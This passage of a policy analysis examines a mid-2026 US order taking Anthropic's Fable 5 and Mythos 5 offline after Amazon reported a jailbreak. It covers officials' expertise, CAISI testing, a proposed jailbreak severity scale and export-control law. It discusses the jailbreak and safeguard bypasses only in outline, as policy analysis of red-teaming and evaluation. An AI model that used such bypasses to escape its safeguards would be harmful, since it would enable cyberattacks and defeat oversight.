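Cybersecurity expertise had also been shrinking elsewhere in government. The Brennan Center reports that the administration had cut a third of the staff of CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks and infrastructure, and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA, which did advise on the Amazon report, avoided steep cuts but lost leaders in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Commerce had also lost a source of information in January 2025, when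 the president revoked an earlier order that included a scheme for collecting developers' test results.

It is still unknown whether officials tested other models before the order. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention. He did not say whether the tests came before or after Lutnick's letter, or whether they included other companies' models. On 18 June, a bipartisan group of four House members asked the department for its technical evaluations, review process and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office.

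The critics' claim that no comparison took place is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. It would be odd if true, because Moussouris says Amazon's own experiment included Opus. An official who read the report carefully would have thought to ask how well the older model had done.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

Officials on 12 June also had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. The severity scale that Anthropic later proposed, and is now drafting with other companies, has four criteria:

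- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization depends on how much human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone could obtain the technique.

Anthropic explains what makes a score low or high but gives no numbers, so the scores below, from 0 to 3, are illustrative. They apply to the finding as it stood on 12 June, first on the assumption that the technique did no more than Amazon reported, and then that it would also have unlocked complete attacks.

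| Criterion | No more than Amazon reported | Complete attacks too | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 | Anthropic says older models could do everything in the report; complete attacks would be close to Mythos's full ability |
| Breadth | 1 | 2 | The technique worked on several pieces of code, but only for one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 | The wording is trivial, but the scripts took several manual steps |
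| Discoverability | 2 | 2 | Anyone might type the words, though few people yet knew that they worked |
| Sum (maximum 12) | 5 | 9 | |
| Product (maximum 81) | 0 | 24 | |

Anthropic does not say how to combine the four scores. Adding them gives the finding a middling 5 even if it gave attackers nothing new, because it was easy to use and easy to discover. Multiplying them gives zero, which fits the critics' principle better because an attacker gains nothing from quick and easy access to help he already has.

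Most of the difference between the two columns comes from capability gain, so officials needed evidence on that above all. A person with the right training would have known to ask for two tests. Testers could have given Amazon's samples to publicly available models, a test that would have taken hours at most. They could then have tried the same wording with Fable 5 on software whose flaws nobody had found, and asked it for a working attack. This second test is slower, but even a few failed attempts would have given officials some evidence.

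The scale is not neutral. Anthropic wrote it after a dispute in which its main defence was that weaker models could do the same, and the scale includes weaker models among the existing tools. Amazon, which reported the finding, is helping to draft the next version. The criteria also leave out the harm done by withdrawing a model, so an official could use a score to judge how bad the jailbreak was, but not whether a shutdown was worth it.

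### Whether a comparison would have changed the decision

On 12 June, before officials acted, Anthropic told them that other available models could easily do the same. Herrera and Nolan report that this did not persuade the officials, who maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

The argument came from Anthropic, the company officials were about to restrict, and they had no quick way to check it. It may have failed to persuade them for those reasons, though it is also possible that no evidence would have moved them. Anthropic had also spent months describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought that "non-technical decision-makers" had heard about uniquely dangerous models for so long that they now seemed ready to ban any model able to secure code. Without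 tests of their own, officials had to choose between Anthropic's alarming description of the model and its reassuring description of the jailbreak. If a government laboratory had told them that Opus gave the same answers, they would not have had to take the company's word for it.

Later events count somewhat against the critics. Anthropic's engineers came to Washington hoping to show that they had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told them that the changes were not good enough and required more, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. So the government did not conclude that there had been nothing to fix, even after people with technical training had taken over the discussions and the critics' comparison was public. However, this account comes from one unnamed official with a reason to make the process look rigorous. The experts may also have been judging only whether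 the repair worked, not whether the original finding had justified the order.

The distrust over the Glasswing list and the reported suspicion of Chinese access to Mythos were unrelated to the Amazon report, so a comparison of models would not have resolved either concern. It would have removed one argument for the order, and might have reduced the urgency enough for officials to ask for a repair over several days. There is no way to know whether losing that argument would have stopped the order.

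### Whether weak expertise produces bad orders

The order was broad and sudden and gave Anthropic little idea of how to comply. Stamos contrasted it with the grounding of an aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has detailed written rules and staff inside Boeing's factories, so when it grounds a plane, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the plane flying again. Anthropic, he said, faced an unwritten standard. Kessler came close to conceding this in July. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards across the government.

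The analogy is fair about clarity but not about speed. The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 and did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. Expert regulators who find a serious fault may keep a product out of use for much longer than 18 days.

Moussouris cites an older case from her own field. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate export controls, added rules on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who reported flaws to software makers or responded to attacks. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work. The case is a good example of officials controlling a tool without understanding who uses it, but governments drafted the rules through a slow diplomatic process, so haste cannot explain their breadth.

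The breadth of the June directive may have been deliberate. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Amodei called Lutnick back on the night of 12 June after realising that the letter in effect meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. On this account, Lutnick understood the effect of his order, and any mistake was in judging Fable 5 dangerous enough to need it.

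Research on government in general partly supports the critics. *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (2004), by the political scientists John Huber and Nolan McCarty, presents a mathematical model of a politician who passes a law and an official who carries it out. The official knows more about policy than the politician and may want something different. The law limits what he may do, and he risks a penalty if the result falls outside those limits. But an official in a weak agency cannot fully control the result, so he may try to comply and fail, or ignore the law and still end up within its limits by luck.

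His incentive to obey is roughly:

chance of being caught × penalty × how much trying raises the chance of a lawful result

In an invented example, trying to obey the law raises the chance of a lawful result from 10% to 90% in a capable agency, but from 40% to 60% in a weak one. If the penalty and the chance of being caught are the same, the official in the weak agency has a quarter of the incentive to obey. Huber and McCarty conclude that politicians find it harder to control weak agencies through legislation. They also find that politicians in such a system have little reason to reform the agency or the courts, so the weakness tends to last.

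Many critics of the order support a statutory framework for testing and approving frontier models. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that Congress should pass one (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). If Huber and McCarty are right, such a law would change little unless Congress also paid for people who could carry it out.

Their model explains the June directive less well. It is a theory that they did not test on data, and they had in mind countries with much weaker bureaucracies than the United States. More importantly, capacity in the model means the ability to achieve intended results. Commerce did very well by that measure on 12 June, since the AI models were offline less than five hours after the letter arrived. The critics' complaint is that officials lacked knowledge, which the model assumes they have.

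David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) compared federal programmes in bureaus run by political appointees with those in bureaus run by career civil servants. It used grades that the White House budget office under George W. Bush had given to hundreds of programmes for their design, planning, management and results. The appointees' programmes scored systematically lower.

Lewis also found that career managers had more experience in the bureau they ran and stayed longer, and that both were associated with better programme grades. The appointees were better educated on average and had more management experience outside government, but neither was related to performance. This evidence suggests that careers in finance like Lutnick's and Bessent's would make them neither better nor worse at running a government programme.

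The study cannot show that a career official would have judged the Amazon report better. Presidents may send appointees to programmes that are already in trouble, which would make the appointees look worse than they are. Lewis allowed for many differences between programmes, but he could not assign managers at random. The grades also reflect routine management over months or years, whereas the officials in June had about a day. A civil servant with thirty years in export licensing might know how to draft the order but understand what Fable 5 could do no better than Lutnick did.

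### Hindsight, interests and hostility

The critics had some advantages over the officials. Anthropic published its retests 18 days after the order, and it is easy to call a danger small after experts have spent that long looking for it. But the letter's signatories can reply that they made their argument on 14 June, and that Anthropic made it on the day of the order.

But hardly any of them had seen the evidence. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, and wrote that her colleagues would stake their reputations on the order being wrong "whatever the paper says". Their view was that taking the best models from defenders does too much harm for any jailbreak report to justify it. That may be right, but it is not a technical assessment of the report, and it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that officials acted without examining the facts. Stamos similarly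 guaranteed that GLM 5.2, a Chinese model released on the day of his interview, could do everything for which officials had punished Fable 5, while acknowledging that nobody had yet published tests of its security skills.

Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, also criticized the letter, saying its statements contradicted each other. He argued that if Fable 5 offers attackers nothing they can't get elsewhere, defenders should be able to get the same help elsewhere too, and so lost little in the shutdown. But the order also took Mythos 5 from the Glasswing partners who were using it to repair their software, and Stamos thought Fable 5 was promising for other defensive work, such as detecting attacks. Korman's point still has some force, because most defenders never had Mythos, and Fable 5's safeguards were so strict that the signatories reported people joking about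 them on launch day.

Many signatories also had a commercial interest in the models. They run or work for companies that build products on them, sell security services or, in Google's case, have their own frontier models to protect from similar orders. Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat. These interests are a reason to want someone else to repeat the comparison, which anyone with access to the models can do, but they don't make it wrong.

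Officials might also have had classified evidence that no outsider could assess. One signatory, Vinh Nguyen, used to be the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, but a former official would not normally see current intelligence. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that almost everything in the public record is second-hand. Secret evidence about who had used Mythos could justify fast action, but it would not make Amazon's finding more serious, and officials told a reporter that this finding had given them "proof".

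Stamos himself doubted that ignorance was the whole explanation. His charitable reading was that officials were worried about cybersecurity and overreacted to something they did not fully understand, but he also suggested that they may have wanted an excuse to punish a company they disliked.

The administration and Anthropic had already clashed over military use of the company's models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they could not agree, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had applied that designation to a US business. Warner said the administration made no secret of its hostility and asked whether something other than national security was driving the order. David Sacks,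 the presidential adviser who gave the first public account of the talks, denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune (2026).

The government's treatment of other companies helps distinguish the two explanations. Officials who wanted to punish Anthropic would have left its competitors alone, and the order did leave out OpenAI's Daybreak, which CyberScoop describes as having similar abilities to find and repair flaws. But Axios reported that by early July OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, was also on hold while the company held daily technical talks about its release. That fits better with an official's statement that any model at the Mythos level would have to go through the administration. Bessent, who received Amazon's warning, had also worked with Wiles to repair relations with Anthropic before the dispute, so he was unlikely to be looking for a pretext.

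Hostility may still have made the lack of expertise worse. According to Kahn, an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her had not helped. Yet she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and she had read the report. Officials who could not evaluate it themselves could have consulted her, but they seem to have given more weight to her politics than to her assessment.

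## The view that the expertise exists but does not decide

The Commerce Department, which issued the June directive, already employed people at CAISI who could evaluate a report like Amazon's. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what it could do. None of this appears to have influenced the order much.

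On this view, the government had much of the knowledge it needed in June, but the officials who made the decision did not have to consult the people who had that knowledge. Hiring more engineers would then do little good, because officials could ignore them too.

### An office with skill and access

The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick kept it running but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Edwards reported that the testing agreements CAISI announced in May 2026 built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. Lutnick had thus reshaped the office he inherited, and it was still expanding its work with developers.

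CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models do what their developers intend. In March CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping information confidential, which matters when neither a developer nor an intelligence agency wants to share its data.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them of unreleased models, which is good evidence that it has access. The number is little evidence of quality, since outsiders can't read most of the results. Developers do speak well of the office. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters in June that it was capable of sophisticated testing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

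OpenAI has an interest in saying so. The same report cites analysts who think companies may worry that national security officials would slow their releases. OpenAI would probably prefer to be examined by a civilian office it has worked with since the Biden years. Still, support for CAISI extends beyond the companies it tests. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, argued that CAISI had the right focus but needed more capacity.

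Even so, having skilled staff in a small office does not mean the government can assess every important model. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the government's ability to check AI systems has not kept pace with the systems' capabilities, and that nobody has a standard process for testing agents, which carry out long tasks without human prompting. CAISI's supporters can claim that it knew more than the officials who decided in June, but it is harder for them to claim that it knew enough.

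### How CAISI lost ground in 2026

In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, but the White House removed him after four days. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, and neither Transformer nor the Wall Street Journal mentions any doubt about his technical ability. Fall replaced him late that month. According to *SCOOP: Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026), Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration.

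CAISI announced its three new agreements on 5 May, but the announcement was gone from the website by the end of the month. Transformer says the Commerce Department gave no explanation. According to the Journal's sources, the instruction to remove it came from White House officials, who were then preparing EO 14409. In July, two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

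A more serious step came in June, when national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the new executive order into effect. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. Others were annoyed because they thought the executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House national security memo from the same period named security officials in its section on AI threats but left CAISI out.

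A body that can't give orders may still persuade officials in private, or publish its findings for Congress, the press and other agencies to use. The halt largely removed the second option. If CAISI had found Fable 5's safeguards strong in early June and said so publicly, Lutnick could still have signed the order, but he would have had to explain why he disagreed with his own department's testers.

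The official reason for CAISI's halt in publishing has also become less convincing. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August, but CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November. The framework had not been made public as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Transformer had reported in July that CAISI would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards, but outsiders could not check this without seeing the framework.

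Other AI testing continued at NIST, CAISI's parent body. In July, NIST announced a separate platform for grading models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Scale AI, a CAISI partner, also published the DualChem results, which included some of CAISI's own work. This suggests that officials were mainly concerned about CAISI's assessments of particular models, which could embarrass a company or contradict a decision.

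Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head. He still held both jobs in November, so even if Fall's departure was routine, the administration was in no hurry to find a permanent successor.

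In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. That autumn the office got its third name, CAISSI, in which the last two letters stand for "super intelligence", the president's term for AI since September (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). By early November its officials had received the request to report informally to the White House.

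### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the June directive, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6. This case is a useful second test because the government acted before the release and had a month to examine the model, compared with about a day for Amazon's report.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the model's "Mythos-like" capability prompted the request. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

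On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave the government the companies' names and received feedback. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected it might have to release the model in stages, but had not expected officials to approve each customer. OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting the release at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but objected to the government choosing his customers, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

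Much of the published evidence about the model's danger came from OpenAI. It reported using 700,000 hours of AI chip (GPU) time to attack its own system and look for weaknesses. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the most capable version, Sol, found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell short of the "critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework.

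CAISI then did further testing, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions. On 7 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light", according to one source quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and the company set the public launch for 9 July. Reuters said in *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the approval.

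A White House official denied that the government had given any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official was right about the law, since EO 14409 created no licensing power, but the statement is harder to believe as an account of what happened, because OpenAI had said openly that it disliked the arrangement and had accepted it at the government's request.

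It is unclear whether CAISI's testing affected the outcome, but it seems to have changed the launch date little, if at all. Before the testing began, Altman had told employees that he hoped for a wide release a "couple of weeks later", and OpenAI eventually set the wide launch for 13 days after the limited one. OpenAI had also planned two more weeks of human testing before the wide launch. CAISI's tests may have found nothing worrying, or they may have been a formality before a launch date that both sides already expected.

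Some evidence counts against the second explanation. OpenAI said that officials supported a wider launch unless the extra testing raised concerns, so a bad result could in principle have stopped it. Lutnick's insistence on testing suggests the same. But two White House offices decided to delay the model, and no account describes CAISI helping to choose the 20 customers. Transformer calls CAISI's role in both the delay and the approval peripheral. CAISI may have had real influence over whether the delay ended, but it apparently had little over whether the delay began or who could use the model in the meantime.

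### The comparison with Britain

People who think the United States neglects its evaluators often point to UK AISI, which does similar work with much more money. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times as much. The difference comes from how they count CAISI's money. The Associated Press counts $10 million a year. Transformer takes the same $10 million from Congress and adds $5 million, half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' technology. Both comparisons imply a similar British budget:

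8 × $10 million = $80 million

almost 6 × $15 million = just under $90 million

Transformer's figure is the better guide to what CAISI can spend this year, while the Associated Press's better reflects what the agency can count on once the loan runs out.

UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. If it has almost six times the money, it can spend up to about twice as much per employee, which might pay for computing power or for salaries closer to those at AI companies.

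The British institute's findings are also easier to see. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. This doesn't prove that the British testers are better, since developers choose what goes in these documents and CAISI may have reported its findings privately or in classified form. But Transformer concludes that UK AISI has been more adept at this work and routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies miss. If so, part of the gap is in technical capacity, and American evaluators need more resources as well as attention.

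UK AISI also has closer links to government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Someone who works for both the institute and the prime minister can tell him about a worrying result the same day. By contrast, Fall met with Anthropic and administration officials on 15 June, after the models were offline.

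The comparison weakens the case for legal authority as the solution, because UK AISI has no power to regulate companies either. Its influence seems to come from money, well-connected staff and its work with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer doubts that the United States could simply copy this, partly because the two governments work differently. Britain also has not had to decide whether to take one of its own companies' leading models offline, so UK AISI's influence has not faced the same test.

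### Giving the office money and a legal footing

CAISI's duties currently rest on decisions by the administration, which can change them without asking Congress. Two proposals in the House of Representatives would write them into law. Transformer described their status in July:

| Proposal | Annual funding | Legal role and location | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Up to $20 million | Puts CAISI's existing role into law; orders a study of moving it out of NIST and giving it more powers | House Science Committee had considered and amended it in late June |
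| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Moves CAISI out of NIST but keeps it in the Commerce Department; has it license private auditors | Draft for discussion, which its sponsors had not introduced |

Two sources told Transformer that lawmakers wanted to authorise an amount closer to the $100 million in the other proposal. But a House rule prevents bills like this one from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. UK AISI would still have at least four times that amount. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, expected the bill to let CAISI do slightly more of its present work, slightly better.

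A budget of $100 million would put CAISI ahead of UK AISI, but an authorization only permits spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act with a provision that would override state AI laws, and most Democrats considered that provision too broad. The sponsors have since tried to pass parts of the bill separately. Either proposal will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January, when Democrats take control of the Senate.

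Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department. The Commerce Department exists mainly to promote economic growth, which could conflict with finding that a profitable model is dangerous. The Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, while the State and Defense departments know more about diplomacy and military use. But moving CAISI would not oblige anyone to listen to it, and Transformer did not expect a move soon.

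The bills address CAISI's insecurity better than its lack of influence. A law would make the office harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who want a stable job. As Transformer describes them, though, neither proposal would have prevented the White House from removing Burns or would require the commerce secretary to consult CAISI before restricting a model. A law could address the lack of influence more directly by requiring the secretary to obtain CAISI's written assessment before such an order, or soon after it in an emergency, and to give reasons if he overrules it.

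### Closer to the White House

The informal reporting line that the Associated Press described could give CAISI some of the influence it lacks, without a new law. Defenders of the arrangement expect it to bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money, and the events of June support their argument about prominence. A small group around the president made the decision within about a day, and a testing office several levels down in the Commerce Department had little chance of being heard in time. If one of that group had been responsible for CAISI, he could have asked its staff on the Friday morning whether older models gave the same answers.

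Formal separation from the White House has not protected CAISI either. It was part of NIST when White House officials removed its director, had its announcement taken down and stopped its publications. If the White House is going to control the office anyway, it might at least listen to the office's staff.

Critics reply that evaluators are useful only if they can report results that their superiors dislike. They fear that evaluators will be pressed to please the technology industry, and Sacks had already warned before the June directive that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. Evaluators could also face the opposite pressure, since an administration in a dispute with one developer might want that developer's model found dangerous. Staff at an office that had lost one director, apparently over his ties to Anthropic, would know the risk of disagreeing.

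Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice is more worried about secrecy. He told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter for the executive to handle privately, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy is justified for some results, such as working instructions for an attack. But CAISI used to publish assessments of models' capabilities and relative performance, so it has experience giving the public useful information without revealing such details.

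A government body can have both influence and independence. UK AISI has staff close to the prime minister, and outsiders can still read about some of its findings. The White House could bring CAISI into its discussions and let it publish again, perhaps after a delay for developers to fix any weaknesses. By November the White House had taken steps towards including CAISI in discussions, but not towards letting it publish.

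Influence that depends on one senior official also ends when he leaves office. The plan reported in October would have put senior CAISI officials partly under Cairncross. *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that he lost his job on 19 November after technology outages at companies and government agencies. Accounts of his departure differ, but one official said he had "lacked the strong cyber credentials" for the post, according to Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026). He had told CAISI's specialists to stop publishing. His acting successor is Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer.

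## The view that security officials must be free to act before the tests are in

Even a well-funded testing office with direct access to the president would need time to check a reported jailbreak. People can keep using the model in the meantime, so officials have to decide before the results are in whether to restrict it. Supporters of the June directive argue that when a warning is credible and the possible harm is severe, officials should be free to restrict the model first and test it afterwards.

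### The administration's reasons

Amazon was a better source than most. As a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, it stood to lose money if Fable 5 went offline, and companies seldom raise false alarms at their own expense. Other companies had also called officials.

The warning concerned a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release without safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, presidential adviser David Sacks wrote that the company had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that it could hardly call a bypass to such a weapon minor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay on 10 June that the government should be able to block a frontier model that presents unacceptable risks. The law professor Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Amodei wanted a third-party assessment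 first, and protection against arbitrary or political decisions. Officials offered neither on 12 June, but they could fairly say that Anthropic accepted in principle that the government should have the power to block a model.

The NSA reportedly told officials that someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, and it may already have seen what the model could do without them. In *The AI Kill Switch*, Ojha cites a report in The Economist that the agency's director told Senator Mark Warner that Mythos had compromised "almost all" of a classified environment within hours. Ojha thinks this was probably a controlled test, and notes that nobody has said what access the model started with or how much people helped it. Even so, an agency that had watched such a test would have good reason to take a report of weak safeguards seriously.

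Some of the harm would also be permanent. An attacker who uses the model to break into a hospital network can leave a hidden way back in that remains after the model goes offline. A foreign laboratory that has collected enough of a model's answers can likewise keep using them to train its own model, a practice called distillation. A source told Semafor that officials feared the suspected Chinese access to Mythos might lead to distillation. A company can switch a model back on within minutes, though its customers will still have lost days of use.

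On the night of the order, an official told Axios that the model also needed to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. By that reasoning, the order could make sense even if Amazon's finding was modest, because it gave the government time to repair flaws that a worse jailbreak would expose. But Anthropic could not have met that condition by fixing its classifier. In his later letters, as reported, Lutnick cited safeguards and the company's commitments but did not mention the hardening, so it is unclear how much this reason mattered.

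Officials also had few gentler options once Anthropic declined to commit to withdrawing the model, because compliance with EO 14409 was voluntary. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix or pause access. A pause of a few days would have given both sides time to test, although Anthropic says it had only 90 minutes to agree to one and received no description of the threat.

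Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later denied that the government had simply taken Amazon's word. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread, S&P Global reported. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, CAISI. His account is better evidence than most of the anonymous ones because he gave it on the record to Congress. But his answers, as reported, do not establish what CAISI learned about Fable 5, or whether it did so before Lutnick signed.

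### The dispute over who had Mythos

Officials can use tests to measure a safeguard, but not to find out whether a developer is being open about who uses its model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so protection depended heavily on which customers were chosen. Officials had approved a list of organisations for an earlier version, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more.

Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic took several days to give officials the additional names, and that the administration began reviewing possible export controls during the delay. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* says that WIRED identified the telecommunications firm suspected of ties to China as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. The company said there was no basis for linking it to China.

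If this account is right, officials had reason to distrust Anthropic's control over Mythos before Amazon called. They could no longer assume that only people they had approved were using the less protected model. That helps explain why the order covered both models, even though the reported jailbreak affected only Fable 5.

The same account also weakens the claim that officials faced a sudden emergency. SK Telecom had lost its access days before the order, and SBS Star's *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* reports that the South Korean participants had not yet put the model to practical use. If officials were already considering export controls, Amazon's report may have affected when they acted more than whether they did. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* adds that the Post's sources were anonymous and that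 the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman. These are reasons to seek confirmation elsewhere, but they don't show that the story is wrong.

### How export control law reached an AI model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), the export lawyer Loveless gives the case for using this law, which is that it has always covered software and intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability it exists to govern.

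BIS usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to everyone. An is-informed letter is quicker because it takes effect as soon as the company receives it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule. It had not previously used one to cover every foreign person in the world.

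Lutnick gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second ground odd, since the regulation concerns a short list of countries and the letter also covered people from all other countries.

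Because of the rule on deemed exports, the order also covered a French engineer in Boston, unless she was a US citizen or permanent resident. Anthropic could use a user's internet connection to estimate her location, but not her citizenship.

Many requests come through software rather than directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that companies build models into sales platforms, coding software and automated tools. An American bank might send Anthropic questions from employees of a dozen nationalities through one account. To obey the letter without shutting off access for everyone, Anthropic would have needed each such customer to check its own staff and software first, which was impossible to arrange in an evening.

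The order's main legal weakness is that a person who uses Fable 5 over the internet may not have received an export. There are three ways to argue that she has:

| What the government could treat as exported | Who would lose access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work | Foreign employees who handle them | They never leave Anthropic's servers, so ordinary users don't receive them |
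| Particular answers, such as code for an attack | Foreign users who obtain those answers | The letter restricted whole models and named no answers |
| Use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long said that using software remotely is not an export |

Commerce needed the third argument to justify its action. But Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that members thought the bureau lacked that power.

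The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can reconstruct much of a model through distillation, so letting the laboratory query the model amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review answers that an engineer can sometimes reverse-engineer a finished program into something like its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national the program as a deemed export. The distillation argument is weak for the same reason, unless the government can show that copying a model is much easier than reverse-engineering software.

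Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress and BIS had not designed these powers for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He thought the law fitted model weights best, but controlling weights would not keep ordinary users from the models. He also thought some of the models' answers might count as controlled technology, but the letter names entire models. The published text therefore supports Bullock's doubts, though a court could still defer to the department's reading.

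### What officials must find, and what judges can check

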